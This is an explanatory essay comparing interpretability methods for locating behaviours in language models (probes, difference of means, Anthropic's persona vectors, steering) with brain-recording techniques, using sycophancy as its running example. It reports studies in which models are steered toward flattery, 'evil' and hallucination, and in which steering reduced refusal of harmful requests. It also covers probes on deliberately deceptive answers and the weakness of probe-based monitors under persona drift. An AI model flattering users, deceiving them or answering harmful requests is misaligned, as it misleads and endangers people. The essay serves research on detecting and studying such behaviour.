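# Locating behaviours inside neural networks, and the comparison with recording from the brain

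## Parts of a network, brain recording, and what a claim of location says

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, each of which combines numbers from other units and passes a number on. Its makers adjust the strengths of the connections between units (the weights) using large amounts of data until the outputs are good enough, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The resulting system works, but no one quite knows how. The field of interpretability tries to find out. One of its most common methods is localisation, in which a researcher picks a behaviour, such as recalling a fact, parsing a sentence or flattering a user, and searches for the internal parts associated with it.

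Neuroscientists were locating behaviours in brains long before anyone tried it in networks, and people often describe the work on networks in the same terms: put sensors on the system, give it a task, and see what becomes active. This description understates how well researchers can measure a network, since they can record all of its activity exactly. But it also makes locating a behaviour sound easier than it is, because a network has no regions in the anatomical sense, and in either system a part can become active during a behaviour without producing it.

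### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. Suppose one of them receives the words "The baseball player swung the bat" and has to continue. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The program then replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. Training has tuned these numbers to reflect what the token can mean. At this stage, "bat" has the same embedding as it would in a sentence about the animal.

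From here on, every token has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The other components read from it and add to it, but it does no processing itself. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The components are arranged in layers (the 2020 model GPT-3 has 96), and each layer adds to every token's stream twice.

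Attention heads make the first addition. A head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each token it computes three short lists, a query, a key and a value, often with 64 or 128 entries each. It compares the query at "bat" with the keys of all the tokens so far and turns the resulting scores into shares that sum to one. Then it mixes the values in those shares and adds the mixture to the stream at "bat". For a receiving token $t$ and source tokens $s$:

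$$a_{t,s}=\mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),\qquad \text{addition at } t = W_O\sum_s a_{t,s}\,v_s$$

Here softmax turns scores into shares, $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the short lists, and the weight matrix $W_O$ converts the mixture back to the length of the stream. If the key at "baseball" matches the query at "bat", information about sport moves from "baseball" to "bat", and the animal meaning can fade. Many heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights.

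The second addition comes from a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h+b_1)+b_2$, where $h$ is the stream at that token. The matrix $W_1$ expands the stream into a list that is typically four times as long. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each entry separately; the simplest version replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $W_2$ shrinks the list back to the stream's length, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are fixed offsets. People usually call the entries of the longer list the "neurons" of a language model. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

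Since each layer only adds, the stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

The residual stream equals the embedding $h_0$ plus everything that the heads and MLPs have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this view central to the work because it lets a researcher examine or remove any one component's contribution. (The formula omits a rescaling step that real models apply.) Researchers record the activations, which are the numbers that all these parts output on a given input. Activations differ for every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

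### What can count as a location

A claim about location in a transformer can refer to a neuron, a head, a whole layer or some set of these. It often refers to a token as well, since the same layer has different activations at "baseball" and at "bat". It can also refer to a direction, which, unlike the others, has no obvious anatomical equivalent.

A direction is a fixed pattern across many units. For example, a layer with two units might have activations of 6 and 2 when the model gives a frank reply, and 2 and 6 when it gives a flattering one. The total activity is 8 both times, so measuring it would not distinguish the replies. Multiplying each activation by the matching entry in the pattern (−1, 1) and adding the results gives −4 for the frank reply and +4 for the flattering one. This sum is the projection of the activations onto the direction, written $\phi^{\top}h(x)$, where $\phi$ is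 the direction and $h(x)$ is the activations for input $x$. It measures how strongly the pattern is present. Real directions run across thousands of units, most of which contribute a little.

There are two reasons to study directions rather than just list neurons. First, the individual entries of the residual stream have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Second, single neurons are often hard to interpret even in the hidden layer of an MLP, where it makes sense to ask what each one responds to because $\sigma$ acts on each separately. Many of these neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

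The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature (roughly, one concept) is a direction that overlaps a little with the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave the idea its name. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

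None of these candidates is a physical region like a patch of brain tissue. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with their connections, leaves the function the network computes exactly the same. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, call this a permutation symmetry and explain why brains lack it. Long nerve fibres take up space and use energy, and cells come in genetically distinct types, so cells with similar functions tend to end up next to each other. Artificial networks also develop maps like those in the visual cortex when modellers add a penalty for wiring length, but standard transformers have no such penalty. A glowing patch in a picture of a transformer layer would therefore show only the arbitrary order in which the computer stores the units.

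A "region" of a network is a list of units, or a direction, that a researcher has picked out. Some structure is built into the network, such as the order of its layers and the weights that belong to each attention head. But no anatomical border marks where a set of flattery neurons ends, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off. The list may also be incomplete. Researchers have found a direction that can push a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues warn that it may not be the only representation of refusal in the model, or a full one.

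### What the brain instruments measure

The oldest way to locate functions in the brain is to study the effects of damage. *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions* traces more than 150 years of attempts to tie functions to areas of cortex, beginning with the inferences that Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke drew from patients with brain injuries. The article also describes problems with this method. Disease does not damage tissue along functional lines, and when later researchers used high-resolution MRI to scan the brains Broca had described, they found that the damage was larger and lay closer to the middle of the brain than he had reported.

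A fine electrode in living tissue can record from a single cell. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used this method to find cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. In human patients, researchers found a cell that responded both to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Coverage is limited because surgeons can safely implant only so many electrodes and, as *A Gaussian Process Model of Human Electrocorticographic Data* notes, they place them where the patient's treatment requires rather than where a scientist would like them.

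Recording from outside the skull covers more of the brain in less detail. According to Williams and Henson (2018), in *Recent advances in functional neuroimaging analysis for cognitive neuroscience*, scalp EEG (electroencephalography) picks up tens of thousands of neurons firing together. Its timing is precise, but the tissue between the neurons and the electrodes blurs the signal, making its source hard to locate. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures the balance of oxygenated and deoxygenated blood, which depends on nearby neural activity. It is accurate to within a few millimetres but cannot separate events less than about a second apart. Keller and Eisenmann put a typical voxel, the smallest volume the scanner distinguishes, at 27 cubic millimetres, which averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* judges that even all non-invasive methods combined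 would not follow cooperating groups of individual neurons.

The basic fMRI experiment contrasts two conditions. For example, people in the scanner look at faces, then at objects, and the researcher maps the voxels where activity differs between the two. A later technique, multi-voxel pattern analysis, trains a classifier on the pattern across many voxels. It can therefore detect differences that leave the overall level of activity unchanged, like the one in the two-unit example, as long as averaging within each voxel doesn't erase them completely.

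Stimulation changes brain activity instead of only recording it. During some operations, a surgeon applies current to the exposed cortex while the patient performs a task, and notes what goes wrong. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) can be used on healthy volunteers because it acts through the skull. In both cases the added current often disrupts normal activity, so "stimulation" may in practice be a brief, reversible lesion. With optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons in animals, an experimenter can choose whether to silence particular cells or make them fire.

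Most of the pairings below follow *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024), which pairs methods from neuroscience with similar methods in AI research.

| In the brain | What it measures or does | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Single electrode | Activity of one cell or a few | Reading one unit's activation |
| Scalp EEG | Summed activity of a large population, moment by moment | No standard counterpart; the nearest would be a layer's average at each token |
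| fMRI contrast | Difference in blood oxygen between two tasks | Contrast: difference in activations between two sets of inputs |
| Multi-voxel pattern analysis | Predicts a stimulus or task from a pattern of activity | Probe: a simple classifier that reads a property from activations |
| Lesion or temporary silencing | Takes away a part's contribution | Ablation: setting a part's activity to zero, to an average or to a value from another input |
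| Activating stimulation | Adds activity | Steering: adding a direction while the model runs |
| Rarely feasible | Replaces activity from one situation with activity from another | Activation patching |

Some of these matches are closer than others. Keller and Eisenmann call probes and multi-voxel pattern analysis essentially equivalent, which seems right, as both train a classifier on a pattern and test it on new data. EEG is the weakest match, because researchers can read a network unit by unit and don't need a blurred average of its activity. The experiment in the last row can be done on networks but mostly not on brains.

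AI companies also use the comparison when presenting their results. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes directions for character traits, including flattery, as "loosely analogous to parts of the brain that 'light up'" with a person's moods. The analogy holds for the method, because Anthropic's researchers found the directions by comparing replies that showed a trait with replies that did not. It fails for the anatomy, because the quantity that "lights up" is a projection onto a direction, which can rise while many of the units involved become less active.

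### Where the comparison breaks down

For the experimenter, nearly all the differences favour the network. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, lists them. Experimenters can record every neuron on millions of inputs, without noise or tired cells, and can return to the same unchanged neurons if they need more data. They know all the connection strengths, which even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would leave out. They can set any unit to any value. Different laboratories can also study the same network. People who study the image-recognition network InceptionV1, for example, all know that the unit labelled 4c:447 detects cars, while a neuroscientist who finds an interesting cell soon loses access to it.

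The remaining difference is that a transformer keeps its activations from earlier words, which affects what a researcher can conclude from a recording. Older language networks, called recurrent networks, read one word after another and stored everything they had read in a single list of numbers of fixed length. By the end of a novel, as Keller and Eisenmann describe it, they had overwritten or compressed most of the beginning. A brain is in a similar position, since whatever it keeps of a sentence's opening has to survive in its present state. In a transformer, the activations at "baseball" remain unaltered when the model reaches "bat", and any later head can use them. If a researcher finds no trace of some information at the current token, the model may still have it a few tokens back.

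Even perfect recording does not remove confounds, though. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes a language model, trained only on written text, whose activations predicted activity in parts of the human brain that process the sounds of speech. The prediction depended on word length, because long written words tend to be long when spoken. When Toneva's group located the model's information about word length and disrupted it, the activations no longer predicted activity in the auditory cortex. Before that test, the model had seemed to resemble the auditory cortex despite never having heard speech. Better sensors would not have exposed the error, because the recorded activations were already accurate. Exposing it took an intervention, and neuroscientists who already understood the auditory cortex well enough to be suspicious.

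Neuroscientists have the same problem with their own instruments, and *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* reports that it has been called the "causality gap" of functional imaging. According to *Methods matter*, their standard remedy is to look first for activity that changes with the behaviour, then interfere with that area and see whether the behaviour is impaired.

### A ladder of claims

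Interference provides much stronger evidence than recording, but it still has limits. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the history of neuroscience with recent work on networks and distinguishes several claims that people tend to conflate. Flattery can illustrate the differences. Suppose a user shows a language model a weak poem and asks for an honest opinion, and the model calls the poem wonderful.

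The weakest claim is that information is present. A probe on some layer can predict, before the reply begins, whether it will be flattering or frank. But networks carry a good deal of information they don't use. Hu and colleagues cite models that encoded linguistic properties their training task did not require. The probe may also have picked up something that only correlates with flattery, such as how anxious the user's message sounds.

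The next claim is that the network uses the information. To support it, a researcher removes or alters that one distinction, changes as little else as possible, and checks whether later activations and the reply change as expected. If the model praises the poem exactly as before, the probe may have found a by-product that the network doesn't use.

A part of a network is causally relevant to a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour. For example, the model might stop calling the poem wonderful when a certain head is switched off. This can happen even if the head holds no information about flattery. If the head helps to keep the text coherent, removing it will spoil the praise along with everything else. A part that normally matters can also seem to have no effect when researchers remove it, because later parts of the network sometimes compensate for the loss, an effect called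 self-repair.

A higher-level claim concerns the part's causal role, the specific operation it performs. The head might detect that the user hopes for praise, or it might raise the probability of words like "wonderful" regardless of what the user hopes for. Switching it off would reduce flattery in either case, so other experiments are needed to distinguish the two. A head that detects the hope should be active even when the model then gives a frank answer, and a head that promotes words of praise should also promote them for excellent work. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state the supposed operation and derive predictions of this sort, including which quantities should stay the same.

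The top level is the organisation of the roles. The model may form a low opinion of the poem that a later part overrides, or the user's hope for praise may prevent one from forming. The parts could be the same in both cases but depend on one another differently. Hu and colleagues illustrate the point with mice that had to hold a planned movement in mind. When experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity soon returned to the planned pattern. When they silenced the area in both halves, its activity did not recover before the delay ended. Each half could evidently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone could not have shown.

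The ladder somewhat simplifies the original. Hu and colleagues describe a procedure that researchers repeat rather than a checklist, and they allow a study to take up only some of the questions, in any order. They also give two cautions that apply to every rung. The first is that results depend on how one measures. The outcome of activation patching, for instance, can vary with the replacement input and the score used. The second is that the kind of part one investigates is itself a hypothesis. Researchers could still decode an animal's task from its prefrontal cortex after leaving out all the individually selective neurons. Similarly, failing to find a flattery neuron is weak evidence against a flattery direction.

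Most published claims of location sit on the lower and middle rungs, where two questions matter most: whether the part produces the behaviour or is only active alongside it, and whether changing the part would change the behaviour. The answers can differ. A part's activity may track flattery reliably without contributing to it, and altering a part's activity can make a model flatter people even if the model does not ordinarily use that part to flatter.

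## Recording activity while a behaviour occurs

To find the parts of a network that produce flattery, researchers usually start by comparing recordings of its activations when it flatters people and when it doesn't. Recording can only support the weakest claim, that information about the behaviour is present. But later experiments alter or remove the candidate parts identified this way, so a mistake at this stage can carry over into those experiments.

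### Differences of means and linear probes

The simplest method is the difference of means. A researcher collects a set $D^+$ of replies that show a trait and a set $D^-$ of replies that don't, records the activations $h(x)$ at one layer for each reply, averages each set and subtracts:

$$d=\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+}h(x)-\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-}h(x)$$

The result, $d$, is a direction. Suppose a layer has only two units, with average activations of (3, 1) over flattering replies and (1, 1) over frank ones. The direction is then (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). To score a new reply, the researcher projects its activations onto this direction, usually after dividing the direction by its length, which here gives (1, 0). A reply with activations (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 2.5, which is closer to the flattering average of 3 than to the frank average of 1. The second unit is more active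 in this reply, but it adds nothing to the score because its average is the same in both conditions.

The subtraction is essential because most of a model's activity has nothing to do with the trait. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of several modes of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), tested a model in 948 social situations under four personas. The activations pointed in almost the same direction whether the persona or the situation changed, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). The trait appeared only as a small deviation, which the researchers isolated by subtracting the activations for a neutral persona in the same situation. Neuroscientists use the same kind of subtraction in the language localizer, which finds language areas by contrasting responses to sentences with responses to strings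 of non-words.

A linear probe instead learns its direction by trial and error, and outputs the probability of the trait:

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples.

The two methods can disagree about which units matter. For example, four replies could have the same averages as above, with activations of (4, 2) and (2, 0) for the flattering ones and (2, 2) and (0, 0) for the frank ones. In both sets the two units rise together, perhaps because both respond to the length of the reply. The difference of means ignores the second unit, so one flattering reply and one frank reply both score 2. A probe with weights (1, −1) gives 2 for both flattering replies and 0 for both frank ones, because subtracting the second unit's activation cancels out the variation the two units share. Someone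 who used the probe's weights to locate flattery would include the second unit, although its average activity is the same for flattering and frank replies.

Researchers often summarise this kind of separation as an AUROC, the chance that a random example with the trait scores higher than a random example without it (ties count as half). Random guessing gets 0.5. In the example, the difference of means gets 0.875 and the probe gets 1. For steering, though, the difference of means works well despite being cruder. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark on which it matched trained probes and beat more complex methods.

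### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, by Runjin Chen and colleagues, applied the difference of means to character traits and automated the whole procedure. The user supplies only a trait's name and a plain-language description. According to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a news summary of the work, the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes pairs of system prompts, the instructions given to a chatbot before the user's message. One prompt in each pair is meant to elicit the trait and the other its opposite ("You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI"). Claude also writes 40 neutral questions, such as how people should treat animals. The model under study answers each question ten times under each prompt.

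A model doesn't always show the trait it is asked for, so the pipeline needs to filter its answers. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) reused the method in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They had a judge model score every answer from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and again for coherence, and kept only the answers that passed on both. They then averaged the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer and subtracted one group's mean from the other's to get the persona vector.

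Anthropic tested the method on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The main traits were "evil", sycophancy and hallucination (making up false information), and some further experiments covered politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

The researchers first tested whether the vector could predict behaviour. They wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, then measured the projection onto the persona vector at the end of the prompt, before the model began its reply. Higher projections were associated with replies that showed more of the trait.

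This is a real prediction, but the prompts differed in how openly they asked for the trait, so the projection may have reflected the request rather than whatever determines whether the model complies. A stricter test would hold the prompt fixed and check whether the projection distinguishes flattering responses from others. *Neural Transparency* (2025) directly measured how closely projections follow the request, using system prompts written at five levels of each trait. The level explained 73–90% of the variation in projections for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, but about 56% for sycophancy and only 34% for hallucination. The vectors for two of Anthropic's three main traits were therefore among the weakest even at tracking instructions.

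The second test was to add each vector to the activations while the model was writing. The "evil" vector made the model talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent facts. Another language model usually judges such effects, and it could have its own biases. *PERSONA* (2026) checked for this by having three models from different organisations score steered replies for ten personality traits, and the scores from all three rose steadily as the steering grew stronger. Steering therefore shows that activity along these vectors can cause the behaviour, at least when an experimenter adds it.

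#### Steering after and during training

Anthropic also used the vectors to counter unwanted effects of training. The researchers built datasets that made models worse in ways that were not obvious from the data. For example, training on wrong answers to maths problems made models more evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucinate. Subtracting a trait's persona vector while the trained model wrote its replies reduced the trait, but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge.

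The alternative, preventative steering, adds the unwanted vector during training and removes it afterwards. If the vector already supplies the shift towards, say, sycophancy that the training data would otherwise produce, the weights need to change less in that direction, and removing the vector removes that shift. In Anthropic's experiments, this limited the trait with little or no drop in MMLU scores.

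Chen and Arditi (2025) measured the trade-off in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which made it hallucinate (state things it had no basis for) more often. Accuracy on the new facts rose from about 6% to 93%. Steering after training, at the strength needed to return hallucination to its original level, cut accuracy to 37%. Steering during training reduced hallucination by the same amount and left accuracy at 79%.

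If this explanation is right, steering away from a bad trait during training should backfire, since the weights would have to compensate. Some evidence supports this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from a persona direction raised broad misalignment from 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same size lowered it. They ran each condition only once, on one model.

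Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They extracted sycophancy and hallucination vectors with Anthropic's unmodified pipeline, on the two models Anthropic had used and a larger Qwen model. They then measured whether the steered models still refused harmful requests, which Anthropic had not done. Training on the trait data without steering had raised trait expression to between 89% and 100%. The table gives the results at the highest steering strength. "Harmful requests answered" is the success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of such requests.

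| Model | Vector added in training | Trait expression with steering | Harmful requests answered, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
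| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

The hallucination vector affected refusal much more than it affected hallucination. This makes its label look doubtful, but the steering may simply have prevented damage from the hallucination data, which had made the models far more compliant than the sycophancy data had. The effect on the traits may also have been weak partly because Tang and colleagues steered at one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at all of them. Each figure comes from a single run. Still, a researcher who had checked only the target trait and MMLU would have missed the largest effect.

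#### Predicting what training data will do

The third use of persona vectors requires no steering. For each prompt $x_i$ in a training set, the researchers compared the reply supplied in the data, $y_i$, with the reply the model would have given anyway, $y'_i$. They then measured how far the two differed along the persona vector $\hat v$, scaled to length one:

$$\Delta P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,y'_i)\right]\cdot\hat v$$

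This projection difference predicted fairly well which datasets would produce which traits. The researchers also applied it to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations. Models trained on the samples with the highest projection differences for sycophancy became more sycophantic than models trained on random samples, and the lowest-scoring samples usually had the opposite effect. The pattern held even after a language model removed the samples that openly showed the trait. Some of the flagged samples were not obvious candidates, such as requests for romantic or sexual roleplay, which scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions, which tended to promote hallucination.

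The vectors come from replies that already show a trait, and it is not clear why they also cause the trait and predict the results of training. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the paper that the mechanism is unknown, but suspects that a persona persists over many tokens, so that recent signs of it predict more of the same.

#### Other models and other traits

Later work has reproduced the basic result but complicated the idea that a trait has one location. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four traits through the training of the open model OLMo-3-7B, and repeated the analysis on a second model, Apertus-8B. In OLMo-3, usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. These early vectors could still steer the finished chatbot, although they were more than 70 degrees from the final ones, a cosine similarity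 of about 0.3. That is well above chance, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a researcher has found the exact direction the model uses, since quite different directions can also steer it.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried 53 traits on two other models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait "natural" if the model already showed it strongly and steering added little, "steerable" if it started low and steering raised it, and "intractable" if the method failed. Qwen3-8B had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural and one intractable, while gpt-oss-20b had 18 steerable, 29 natural and five intractable. They could not extract a vector for the remaining trait, "evil", in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the evil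 answers needed for the contrast. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. A contrast works best on behaviours that a model can show but usually doesn't, and sycophancy and hallucination are among the traits that respond most.

Other researchers have looked for the components that write these directions into the residual stream. *Steering at the Source* (2026) traced persona control in Anthropic's two original models to three attention heads in one layer.

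### Information that is present but not used

Experiments on small language networks that predate today's chatbots gave evidence that networks carry information they don't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained such networks to judge whether one sentence followed from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from a network trained on this data with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%.

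Most of this information came from the ready-made word embeddings that the networks started with. When a network of the same type started with random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from about 82% to 61%, which is still above chance. In an artificial task, the networks also encoded properties that were pure noise for that task. This can happen because training rewards correct answers and usually doesn't penalise a network for carrying extra information. Barez and colleagues describe some of this extra information as left over from earlier processing.

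The natural follow-up is to delete the information and see whether anything changes, which Elazar and colleagues did in 2021 with a method they called amnesic probing. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that how well a probe could read a property did not reliably predict how much the network's performance depended on it.

In current models the gap can be large enough to produce wrong answers. In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when a model picked the wrong item from about 50 candidates, a probe on the final layer could still recover the right one 74% of the time. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes classified negated statements as true or false almost perfectly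 in every model, but several models did not use this information in their answers until post-training.

Laubrock tested whether the models could tell German texts written by people from those written by AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, as did simple counts of word sequences, but the models' answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round, rating human texts as more artificial than AI ones. A general bias towards answering "human" could not cause this reversal, since it would affect all texts alike. The information must have reached the answers in a distorted form or not at all. On average, post-training made these judgements worse.

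Tiwari and colleagues asked which parts of a probe's direction the model relies on. They took a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the probe's direction into features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features. They then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists.

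When they removed the shared features, up to 27% of the model's answers changed. Removing the same number of features from the probe's list alone changed 6% of answers, and removing random ones changed 1%. In a stricter test, they chose the features using half of the statements and measured the effect on the other half. The contrast was weaker there, at 12%, 8.5% and 1% respectively. The researchers had also picked the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, so removing them should have had a somewhat larger effect. More tellingly, features the probe relied on heavily often had little influence on the answer, and nobody could have identified these features from the probe's weights.

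The size of the gap varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) read relations between broader and narrower concepts from all four models it studied, but in Qwen3 14B the directions it found often gave only weak control over the model's word predictions.

A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since the model may encode it in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. *Before the Choice* (2026) states the general rule that a failed detection is evidence about the instrument used and the activations it examined, and does not show that the whole model lacks the information.

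### Reverse inference and base rates

Even if a direction is active in nearly every flattering reply, an active direction may not mean flattery. Neuroscientists call the mistake reverse inference, after a 2006 paper by Russell Poldrack. Brain-imaging studies typically establish that a certain area becomes active when people perform a certain mental process. Researchers would then see the same area active in a new experiment and conclude that the process must be taking place. But most areas take part in many processes. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, list reverse inference among the statistical troubles of neuroimaging that they think interpretability now faces in its own form. (They also show that a probe can find apparent structure in a network with random weights.)

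Bayes' rule shows how serious the mistake can be. Suppose a direction counts as active when the projection passes some cut-off. It is active in 90% of flattering replies and 10% of other replies, and 5% of all replies are flattering. Then:

$$P(\text{flattery}\mid\text{active})=\frac{0.9\times0.05}{0.9\times0.05+0.1\times0.95}=\frac{0.045}{0.14}\approx0.32$$

Out of 1,000 replies, 50 are flattering, and the direction is active in 45 of them. It is also active in 95 of the 950 other replies. So when the direction is active, the reply is flattering in 45 of 140 cases, or 32%. For that share to reach 90% without missing any more flattery, the direction could be active in only 5 of the 950 other replies.

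Published tests can hide this problem because they often use equal numbers of examples with and without the behaviour. On such a set, the behaviour would be present 90% of the time when the same direction is active. AUROC doesn't reveal the problem because it doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is. The base rate also changes with the situation. If half of the model's replies are flattering when users beg for praise of a poem, an active direction again indicates flattery correctly 90% of the time, although nothing inside the model has changed.

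With a 32% hit rate, a flag would be poor grounds for calling a particular reply flattery. Flags would still be quite helpful for choosing which training samples to inspect or leave out, because the flagged samples would contain more than six times the usual share of flattery.

### Better contrasts

Many of the 95 false alarms in the example might be replies that praise good work or agree with a user who is right. A direction found by comparing warm replies with cold ones would be active in all of these, so the most direct remedy is to compare cases that differ only in the behaviour of interest.

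Vennemeyer and colleagues did this with simple sums and factual questions. A user might say that 18 − 12 is 5 and ask the model what it thinks. The researchers varied whether the user's claim was correct and, separately, whether the reply contained praise such as "You are brilliant". They used only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, since a model may agree with a user because it doesn't know the answer. They also included phrases that look like praise but aren't, such as "perfectly adequate", so that the direction would not just respond to certain words.

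In the early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had dropped to about 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both throughout the layers. Adding any one of the three directions mainly changed the corresponding behaviour and had little effect on the other two. A "sycophancy direction" taken from an early layer would therefore be just as active when the model agreed with a user who was right, and reducing sycophantic agreement need not reduce flattery.

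This study also shows the value of measuring rival traits at the same time. In the 1,000 replies above, suppose a second direction tracks deserved praise and is active in 80 of the 95 false alarms but only five of the 45 real cases. Setting those 85 replies aside leaves 55, of which 40 are flattering, so the hit rate rises from 32% to 73%. This misses five more real cases, but it doesn't require improving the original direction. Tang and colleagues' results on refusal support doing the same for steering, where the rival behaviours are the possible side effects.

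The remaining safeguard is to test the direction in settings that were not used to find it. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, trained probes on five sycophancy datasets and tested each probe on the other datasets. The datasets fell into two clusters. Probes worked well on datasets in the same cluster but poorly on those in the other, which suggests either that the model has more than one kind of sycophancy or that the probes had learned quirks of the data. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness also changes when a prompt gives the model a different character. A probe built on the default assistant may therefore be least reliable when the model has drifted away from that persona, which is when a monitor would be most useful.

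Mahadik and Skapars improved transfer by restricting the probes' inputs. They had a model answer questions as characters such as a flatterer, a yes-man, a critic and a sceptic, and found the three directions along which the characters' average activations differed most. Probes that used only the activations' coordinates along these directions generalised better to most new datasets, though some did worse on the data they had trained on. Deriving a single set of directions from both sycophantic and deceptive characters also helped probes transfer between the two behaviours. These shared directions are useful for detecting misconduct of any kind, but less useful for distinguishing flattery from deception.

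## Reading neurons and learned features one at a time

A contrast starts from a behaviour that the researcher has already named, and it can only find what differs between two sets of inputs. Other researchers examine a network one unit at a time, work out what each unit does, and try to build a catalogue in which anyone could look up the units behind flattery or a particular fact. The catalogue depends heavily on what counts as a unit. Researchers began with neurons, then largely replaced them with features that a second network learns. In late 2026, several groups argued for returning to neurons.

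### Single cells and population codes

Neuroscientists also began with single units. Hubel and Wiesel found their edge-detecting cells partly by luck. According to *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, they had spent hours showing a cat everything they could think of, and the cell they were recording had stayed mostly silent. Then the edge of a glass slide, moving in the projector, swept a shadow across the cat's visual field, and the cell fired rapidly.

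Researchers later found cells that respond to more complex things. In the 1970s Charles Gross's group found cells in the temporal lobe of monkeys that responded to hands or faces, and the human cell that responded to Halle Berry seemed to respond to no one else. But many cells must respond to her, because the surgeons had placed only a few electrodes among many millions of cells, and the researchers would almost certainly have missed a single one. Most of these cells probably also respond to other things that nobody thought to show the patient, so the finding is not evidence that the brain has one cell for each person.

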